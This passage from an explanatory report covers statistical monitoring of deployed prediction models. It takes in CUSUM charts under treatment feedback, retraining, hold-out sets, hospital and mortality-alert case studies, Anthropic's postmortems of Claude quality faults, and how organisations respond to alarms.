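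The researchers also broke the constant-bias assumption by having clinicians give more weight to an unrecorded risk factor. The chart's power (its chance of detecting the change in outcomes) fell most, by 30%, when this began at the same moment as the change. They consider this timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model's performance fell. But clinicians may well notice within days that many flagged patients look well, and the example of the sicker patients shows that the bias can change without clinicians deciding to behave differently. In that example the change in outcomes is also completely hidden, so the loss of power can exceed 30%, the largest they simulated.

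### When a retrained model raises no alarm

Many organisations update their models regularly, which can remove the problem before the chart detects it. The preprint tested this with an ensemble of three models, one trained on all past data, one on the last 400 observations and one on the last 200. After a large change that shrank the effects of the inputs by 80%, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a smaller change of 50%, retraining reduced the share of runs with an alarm to below half, because the model often recovered its calibration first. The published version, which used a setting with stronger clinician trust, reports the same pattern for the small change but no significant extra delay for the large one, so the effect on large changes seems to depend on the setting.

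Retraining can also cause alarms when the data have not changed. With a target of 10%, the chart raised an alarm in about 10% of runs with a retrained logistic regression when it measured changes in percentage points, and in 16% when it measured them in log odds. For *gradient-boosted trees*, which combine many small decision trees, the preprint reports alarms in 19% and 24% of runs, respectively. In the published version, no method exceeded 20%. Some of the extra alarms were justified, because the trees did not stay perfectly calibrated even though the researchers recalibrated them after each update. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring changes in percentage points, which users also understand more easily.

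They then applied the method to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The team trained the model on data up to May 2019, locked it, and began monitoring in December 2019 with a false alarm probability of 20%. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible causes include a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health.

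In a second run, the team retrained the model after every ten observations. They used 40% of the patients for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, because using the same outcomes for both would invalidate the test. This time the chart raised no alarm. The model's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.63 in the preprint and from 0.54 to 0.59 in the published version.

The two runs are not a fair comparison. Splitting the data made the initial sample take longer to collect, so monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, whereas the locked model's chart had started to rise in May. The second run's baseline therefore included months of pandemic data, and its chart could easily miss the change. The records test the method on selectively treated patients but not on feedback, because no hospital was using the model and its predictions could not have influenced treatment.

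A missing alarm can mean that monitoring failed or that the problem was fixed, depending on what the alarm was for. If its purpose is to protect patients from wrong risk estimates, it is no longer needed once the model has recovered its calibration. But if the laboratory system is corrupting an input, retraining may teach the model to ignore that input. The model's predictions will then be calibrated again but less informative, and without an alarm nobody will repair the laboratory system. In the extreme case, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

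A department that retrains its model could keep a locked copy of the original, score every patient with both versions and chart both. An alarm for the locked copy alone would suggest that conditions have changed and the updated model has kept up. The chart for the locked copy must also account for the updated model's predictions, because clinicians act on those. The department should also chart the AUC, adjusted for who receives treatment.

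### Three criteria for a model that predicts under each treatment

The untreated-only chart tests one property of one kind of prediction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several properties that a hospital might monitor. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The model gives each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment after five days, and the clinician chooses between the two options.

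Criterion 1 requires the model's average positive and negative predictive values to stay above set limits. The *positive predictive value* is another name for precision, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of patients predicted not to return who don't. Criterion 2 applies the same limits to each of several subgroups, because an average can hide a decline in one group, as Dolin and colleagues also warn. Criterion 3 requires that predictions are not over-confident for any kind of patient, meaning that no predicted risk is more extreme than the true one by more than a tolerance δ. If δ is less than 10 percentage points, a prediction of 80% for patients whose true risk is 70% breaks this rule, and so does a prediction of 10% when the true risk is 20%.

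For criterion 1, the chart is

C_t = max over τ, a, v of Σ (c_av − 1{Y_i = v, A_i = a}/p_i) × 1{ŷ_i(a) = v},

where the sum runs over patients τ to t. Here a is a treatment option, v is a predicted result (return or no return), c_av is the required predictive value, and ŷ_i(a) is the model's prediction for patient i under option a. Y_i is what happened, A_i is the treatment the patient received, and p_i is the probability of receiving that treatment. An expression of the form 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The chart for criterion 2 computes the same sum within each subgroup, multiplies it by a weight for that subgroup and takes the largest.

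### Inverse-propensity weights and their failure

Dividing by p_i is called *inverse-propensity weighting*. Each patient stands in for similar patients who were treated differently. Suppose the department's records identify the sicker half of its flagged patients, and the untreated risk is 60% in that half and 20% in the other. Clinicians treat 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others. Of 100 flagged patients, 10 sicker ones and 40 others remain untreated, and 6 + 8 = 14 of these 50 need intensive care, a rate of 28%. The sicker patients had a 20% chance of being left untreated, so each untreated one counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The others had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted total is 6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40 per 100 flagged patients, which matches the true untreated risk of 40%.

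The method fails when clinicians treat nearly everyone in a group. If they treat 99% of the sicker patients, each untreated one counts as 100, so a single admission can move the chart as much as 100 would. The department would then need about 20 times as many flagged patients for an equally precise estimate. If clinicians treat every sicker patient, there are no untreated ones to represent the group. Statisticians call the requirement that everyone has some chance of each treatment *positivity*. A better model makes positivity more likely to fail, because clinicians follow it more closely. In the first study, a weighted CUSUM had no power when trust was high, even with the true probabilities.

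A hospital that randomises treatment knows these probabilities. If it only observes treatment, it has to estimate them from data collected after the model goes live, which delays the start of monitoring. It must also watch for later changes in how clinicians make treatment decisions.

Criterion 3 avoids weights. Its chart is

C_t = max over τ, k of w_k Σ [s_i(f_i − Y_i) − δ] × 1{patient i is in subgroup k},

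where f_i is the predicted risk under the treatment the patient received, s_i is +1 if the model predicts a return and −1 if it doesn't, and w_k is the subgroup's weight. With δ = 0.02, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% adds 0.78 by staying well and subtracts 0.22 by returning. If the true risk is 80%, this averages −0.02, and if it is 70%, it averages +0.08. When the model is well calibrated for every kind of patient, the average is negative in any mix of patients, including the mix that clinicians chose to treat.

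| Criterion | Ease of interpretation | Requirements with observed treatment | Requirements with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average predictive values | High | No unmeasured confounding, positivity, a period to learn treatment patterns | Positivity |
| 2. Predictive values in subgroups | High | The same, plus limits for each subgroup | Positivity, limits for each subgroup |
| 3. No over-confidence | Medium | No unmeasured confounding | No further assumptions |

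An alarm under criterion 3 is harder to act on because it may come from one small subgroup, and it may mean that the model was never well calibrated for that subgroup.

### Results over 4,000 patients

Feng and colleagues simulated streams of 4,000 patients in which the true risks changed after the first 500, and set each chart's probability of a false alarm over the whole period at 10%. They tested 12 settings, which combined the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), the outcomes it applied to (those with or without follow-up), and the patients it affected (all of them, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or a subgroup that they didn't).

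In the observed data, clinicians followed the model closely. If the model predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 points, the patient had a 95% chance of getting an appointment. The randomised design lowered this to 73%, which still favoured the recommended option. A patient with the same prediction who did not get an appointment had a weight of about 21 in the observed data and 3.7 in the randomised data.

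A naive chart, which computed predictive values from observed outcomes without adjustment, varied in how quickly it detected a change. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, but partly for the wrong reason, because putting the model into use had already lowered the observed positive predictive value. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

Among the charts that allowed for feedback, criterion 3 was consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or confined to a subgroup. Either criterion 1 or criterion 2 came second, depending on how widespread the change was and whether the charts tracked the affected group.

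Randomisation helped only when outcomes changed for patients with follow-up, and it slowed detection when outcomes changed for patients without follow-up. Most patients in the observed data had no follow-up, so randomising moved some of them into the follow-up group and left less data about patients without it. For criterion 3, randomisation made little difference in either case. The researchers conclude that criterion 3 with observed treatment is a reasonable choice for this model, although the hospital may have to recalibrate the model first.

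The simulated changes suited criterion 3 particularly well. They moved every affected risk towards 50%, which by definition makes predictions over-confident. If risks had moved towards 0% or 100% instead, the predictions would have become too cautious, and its chart has no term that detects this. Treatment also depended only on the model's predictions, so the assumption of no unmeasured confounding was true by design. Two other choices worked against criterion 3. The researchers set the thresholds in a way that made the charts for criteria 1 and 2 more sensitive, and they assumed that the hospital had estimated the treatment probabilities without error.

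### Withholding predictions from a random few

A *hold-out set* is a randomly chosen group of patients whose clinicians don't see the model's predictions. Withholding predictions is less intrusive than randomising treatment, because clinicians can still treat anyone they think needs it. The department can score these patients in the background and compare the scores with their outcomes under ordinary care.

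*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) makes the main argument for this design. It warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a hold-out set, even if the hospital records every treatment. The untreated-only chart can still detect changes, because a constant bias cancels when the chart compares two dates, but that bias remains in any model trained on the same patients. The department could therefore get a valid alarm from its untreated patients and still need a hold-out set to build a replacement model.

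Withholding flags from staff puts the flagged patients at greater risk. In the department, a flag lowers a patient's risk of intensive care from 40% to 30% on average. If nobody gives early treatment without a flag, every ten withheld flags lead to about one more patient in intensive care. The next table uses the cautious threshold for one false alarm a year and a fall in untreated risk from 40% to 33%.

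| Share of patients in the hold-out set | Flags withheld per year | Extra patients in intensive care per year | Time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 183 | 18 | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 730 | 73 | 10 months |
| 50% | 1,825 | 183 | 5 months |

The fault puts about 256 more patients a year in intensive care. A 5% hold-out set detects it far too slowly to protect them, and a large one does substantial harm in every year without a fault. A small set is more useful as a check on the untreated-only chart. After three months, it contains about 46 flagged patients, which is enough to show that the 20% rate among untreated patients is below the true rate of 40%, but much too few to show whether the gap between the two rates has since narrowed to 13 points.

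*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the design under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating people justly. It also discusses informed consent, truth-telling and *equipoise*, which means genuine uncertainty about which option is better for the patient. Equipoise is easiest to defend when a model is new or staff have reason to doubt it, and hardest when the model has a proven benefit, which is also when strong feedback makes clean data most valuable. The design also raises a question of justice, because patients in the hold-out set bear the risk while later patients get the better model.

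Without a hold-out set, the department can keep an ageing model or retrain it on outcomes that the model has already altered, and either choice can harm every future patient. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* bases its main ethical defence of hold-out sets on this lack of a good alternative. It acknowledges that some settings cannot leave even one patient without a score and will have to use a worse model. The case for a hold-out set is strongest where each missing prediction does little harm, so a hospital might accept one for a nausea model but not for a sepsis alert.

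Research since 2024 has added ways to find out whether feedback exists. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes OP-AB, which intervenes on a set number of cases to test whether predictions alter outcomes and gives a yes-or-no answer. Because the answer may change, the paper's appendix describes how to repeat the test as a monitor. A department could use it to learn when feedback has started or stopped, and so when an unadjusted chart is safe. Repeated tests need a limit on false alarms, as daily significance tests do, and a positive answer does not show whether the model has deteriorated. Fybish and Susnjak point to monitoring based on the affected data as an option where hold-out sets are impractical. However, the evidence for both of Feng's designs still comes from simulations and one set of past records, and no published test on a live model supports either.

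## What deployed monitors have found and what follows an alarm

Simpler charts have already run on live systems, and several hospitals and one AI developer have published what their monitoring caught and missed.

### Monitoring clinical models

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a year of monitoring a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will grow bacteria. The researchers scored patients as their data came in, over 3,035 visits. Each month they charted two measures of ranking, including the AUC, and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. None of the three crossed its limits, although 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the training data contained no such cases. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below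 its limits, probably because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. The team saw no need to recalibrate the model.

The test was not very sensitive. With about 250 patients and 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, and the recorded values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. If the limits are three standard errors from the mean, a lasting fall from 0.78 to 0.70 would cross them in only about one month in ten. The year without alarms therefore rules out a collapse but not a moderate decline. Physicians never saw the predictions, so there was no feedback. Once they use the model to skip cultures for low-risk patients, those patients will have no labels.

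The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 radiology models of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe control charts of how often each model runs. The counts for two models dropped to zero. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped receiving scans because their description had changed and no longer matched the routing rule. Support staff ran the model on request until the team corrected the rule. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after a change to the hospital's systems. An alternative was already in use, so the team retired the model.

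During 2024, a model that outlines arteries in the head and neck increasingly failed to produce any output. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. The team found the cause only after pooling the reports in its annual review. Most of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner, and they were caused by very large images and thin slices. The team stopped sending such images to the model and developed a new model. All these faults concerned the supply of images or failed runs, and a count of runs can't show whether a model's answers are right.

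Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored model outputs. In their service, each hospital analyses its own data and shares only summaries. They tested it by running stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts, the public bodies that run British hospitals, through two commercial models. For each finding a model could report, they ran CUSUMs adjusted for age and sex and designed to detect a doubling or a halving of the odds of a positive result. They used simulated streams to set each CUSUM's false alarm probability at about 5%.

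Four charts raised an alarm on the 898 X-rays from the first trust. One model reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often. The other model reported more masses in the centre of the chest than expected. Eighty charts, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce four false alarms on average, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some or all of these alarms may be due to chance.

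A separate check flagged 78 images as unusual, and most of them had flaws, such as poor positioning. However, the researchers set the cut-off a little above the 90th percentile of the same images. A cut-off set this way would flag nearly a tenth of any collection, so the check can find poor images but can't detect an increase in their number.

The study also tracked whether X-ray readers accepted the models' output. At the second trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Without true diagnoses, the researchers couldn't tell whether the readers had become too trusting or had learned that the models were reliable. They also lost the second trust's other monitoring data, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days. If the lender kept data for 30 days too, it would delete each loan's record two months before learning whether the borrower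 had defaulted.

### Mortality alerts in English hospitals

The fullest record of what follows a CUSUM alarm comes from monitoring hospitals rather than models. Since 2007, Imperial College London has run risk-adjusted CUSUMs of deaths in 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at England's acute hospital trusts. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. An early alert helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

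Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts up to October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the others, for example because they involved few deaths or repeated a recent alert. The letters went out a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its threshold. Of 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, asked trusts to investigate 154:

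| What the trust found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in both care and coding of records | 55 | 36% |
| Coding problems only | 22 | 14% |
| An unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| Nothing to improve | 17 | 11% |
| No review or no stated cause | 6 | 4% |

Trusts found care that could be improved after 69% of these alerts, and after 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. But reviewers who know about an alert are looking for problems, and they might find as many in a hospital without one. Cecil and colleagues suggest auditing random case notes in hospitals with and without alerts, which would test this.

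A second study followed deaths after 172 of the alerts. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, report that the relative risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. Their monthly averages give a less dramatic picture:

| Period | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 months before the end of the alert month | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
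| Three months ending with the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1–3 after the alert | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 10–12 after the alert | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

The ratio fell by 40% from the alert to the last row. The 61% seems to compare the later risk with the level it would have reached if the rise before the alert had continued. Most of the fall came in the first three months, before a typical trust had received its letter. Some hospitals may have noticed the deaths and acted on their own. *Regression to the mean* probably explains part of the fall too, because a chart tends to cross its threshold after a run of bad luck, which is unlikely to continue. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the alerts saved lives.

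Even the strict threshold produced many false alarms, because there were so many charts. With 135 trusts and 122 groups, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each chart gives about 16 a year. The researchers estimate that chance could account for up to 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) over the three years studied.

### Quality losses in a language model

A language model has no single outcome like death or default, so its developer has to decide what to count. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Users complained, but the complaints looked like normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic worsened the fault, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. Two other bugs,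 introduced in late August, disrupted how models chose their words. The company opened an investigation in late August and made most of its repairs between 2 and 12 September.

The company's tests had missed the loss, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Averaging over all requests would also have hidden the first fault. If 5% of answers are normally poor and the wrong servers double that rate, the overall rate rises only to 5.04% when 0.8% of requests are affected, and to 5.8% when 16% are. A separate chart for the affected servers would show a rise from 5% to 10%.

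Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another drop in quality, this time in the company's programming tool. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first, and two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. A broader set of tests later linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Users noticed the problems first in both years, but neither account mentions an alarm threshold for complaints. A count of complaints per thousand requests, split by product version and server type, would have given the company an outcome stream to monitor.

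### Working through an alarm

The date of the CUSUM's last restart estimates when the change happened. NHS Blood and Transplant, which monitors transplant centres, starts its investigations from that date. Under its *Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025), a centre receives a list of the deaths or failed transplants since its CUSUM was last at baseline. Its clinical director has to explain each one, usually within four to six weeks. The lender could likewise review a sample of the applications it has declined since its own CUSUM last restarted.

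It makes sense to begin with the quickest checks:

1. *Data feed.* The team looks for missing records, blank fields, changed units and renamed categories. Half of the investigated mortality alerts involved coding problems, and at the Mayo Clinic a changed description was enough to stop a model.
2. *Who is arriving.* The team compares the mix of people with the baseline and checks whether a risk-adjusted chart also raised an alarm. In the mortality system, a changed mix rarely explained an alert by itself, as one would expect from charts that already adjust for it.
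3. *The model.* The team lists every release, cut-off and setting that changed near the estimated date. It can also run stored applications from the baseline period through today's system. If their scores have changed, the cause is in the software and not in the applicants.
4. *Policy and staffing.* The team asks who changed a rule, a rota or a way of working. The Mayo Clinic traced a sudden peak in the use of one model to a new user who was opening the wrong results, and it improved its training material.

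The first cause found for an alarm may not be the only one. More than a third of the investigated mortality alerts involved problems in both coding and care. In those cases, a trust that only corrected its codes would have missed the problems in care. Two of the three changes to Anthropic's programming tool also overlapped. The company restored the default amount of reasoning on 7 April, but the bug that discarded earlier reasoning remained for another three days.

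### Who may pause the model

If an alarm points to serious harm, the organisation may have to act before it knows the cause. Anthropic reversed one of its 2025 changes on Sonnet 4 although it had not reproduced the bug there, despite trying. Rolling back a change is easy when an earlier version is available. If people have to take over from the model, the organisation needs enough staff to do the work. When the Mayo Clinic's artery model failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries, compared with 19 when they could correct the model's draft.

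Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety organisation ECRI, asked hospitals to answer "Who has the authority?" before introducing a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions: overriding the model immediately, suspending it across a unit, and putting it back into use. The emergency department might let any clinician override a score and the senior nurse on duty suspend the model, but require the medical director's approval to restart it. A nurse who suspects a fault at 3 a.m. could then act without waiting for a meeting, and staff could not restart the model just because they were busy.

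NHSBT may begin a site visit to a transplant centre after repeated signals or an unsatisfactory explanation, and members of the review panel must have no links to the centre. As a last resort, if the centre doesn't correct persistent problems, NHS England's representative can request a temporary closure. This gradual approach suits a rare operation better than a lender's model that makes 1,000 decisions a day, because the model would make about 30,000 decisions during a month's wait for an explanation.

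### Restarting the chart

After an alarm, the team has to reset the CUSUM total to zero or the chart will stay above its threshold. Whether to keep the baseline depends on what caused the alarm. If the team has repaired a fault, it should keep the old baseline and start the chart with decisions made after the repair. If the organisation has deliberately changed its policy, the team needs a new baseline from a stable period after the change. If nobody has found a cause, keeping the old baseline means a persistent fault will raise another alarm.

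In that last case, the lender could restart its total at 4, halfway to its threshold of 8. If approvals are still at 55%, the next alarm comes after about 780 decisions instead of 1,400. If nothing is wrong, restarting at 4 adds only about a 2% chance of an early false alarm.

If the baseline is recalculated automatically, it can come to include data from the fault. Cook and colleagues base the limits for their run counts on data from before the current calendar year, so a new fault does not affect the limits until January. The team would then have to exclude the faulty weeks by hand.

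NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) for all maternity services. MOSS runs a CUSUM of stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at term and compares each unit with a three-year national rate. If a unit with 1% of births has twice the normal death rate for one year, the national rate rises by only about 0.3%, whereas a three-year baseline from that unit alone would rise by a third. Worse outcomes across every unit can still raise the national baseline, which also can't account for a unit that treats unusually ill babies.

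NHS England's *Frequently asked questions on MOSS* explains that developers also considered a fixed reference period, which would have become outdated. However, recalculating the rate every year can "undo" an earlier signal. An organisation that updates its baseline should therefore store each alarm with the baseline and threshold in force at the time.

MOSS has an amber and a red threshold, and its chart resets after a red signal. NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide* warns that the reset does not mean the problem is solved. A companion chart of excess deaths never resets, so staff can still see the whole history.

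### What false alarms do to attention

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many have proved false. It can cancel the benefit of a sensitive chart. If the lender allows one false alarm a month, it detects a fall to 55% in about 0.8 days on average, compared with 1.3 days if it allows one a year. But if staff dismiss every second alarm from the more sensitive chart and restart it, its average rises to 1.6 days.

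The designers of the mortality alerts chose their strict threshold because they expected frequent false alarms to erode confidence. Repeated alerts do seem to have received less attention. Cecil and colleagues found that the regulator pursued 44% of alerts when the same trust had had one for the same condition within the past year, and 79% of the others. This may have been sensible, because trusts that investigated found problems in care after 52% of repeated alerts and 75% of single ones, and a repeated alert may also have overlapped with an open investigation. The regulator recorded no reason in its files for most of its decisions, so the figures can't show how much of the difference was due to fatigue and how much to good judgement.

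MOSS will be a larger test. NHS England's *Methodology and data sources* gives the amber threshold an ARL of 20 and the red one an ARL of 100, and equates these with 95% and 99% confidence that a signal is not due to chance. An ARL can't establish that confidence, because the share of signals that are false also depends on how often real changes occur. The system calculates expected deaths by month, so the ARL probably counts months. In that case, 100 units with normal death rates would produce about five false amber signals a month, or 60 a year. If the death rate doubled in five units a year, more than 90% of amber signals would be false.

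Each signal requires a safety check within eight working days. NHS England makes the unit's senior leaders responsible for the check and requires an executive to approve the result. If the signal is red, someone from outside the trust must also review the check. Units have to practise the procedure at least once a year. NHS England tells staff who worry about constant signals that the system has been validated against producing too many, and compares it to a smoke alarm that errs on the side of safety. That comparison holds only if people keep responding to signals, which NHS England could test by recording how thorough the checks are after a unit's first, second and third signals.

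### Who does the monitoring

Many hospitals do not yet monitor their AI tools enough for alarm fatigue to arise. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI tools, mostly because the tools were still in early trials. The most common method was to compare the model's results with radiologists' reports by hand, and only one person described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports. The researchers had sought out radiologists with an interest in AI, so monitoring may be even less common among other radiologists.

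Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist did the work voluntarily, without pay or recognised hours. Several interviewees doubted the value of a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, because busy colleagues don't press it and those who do tend to report errors more often than correct results. An error rate calculated from these clicks would change with staff workload even if the model stayed the same. Another interviewee wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event" because hospitals don't know what to report to the vendor without one.

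Most thought vendors and hospitals should share responsibility, but one said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring. US hospitals have asked regulators to make the division clearer. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to pursue standards for vendors and developers that match the risk of each device. ECRI's *AI resources* lists its response to the FDA's request for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use.

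On 18 November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. ECRI has also expanded its medical device problem-reporting network to cover AI and has received the first reports. The network could reveal a fault that is too rare for any one hospital to recognise, but it depends on staff noticing and reporting problems. Reports alone also don't show how often a device was used, so hospitals would need to supply those counts before anyone could calculate a failure rate or set an alarm threshold.
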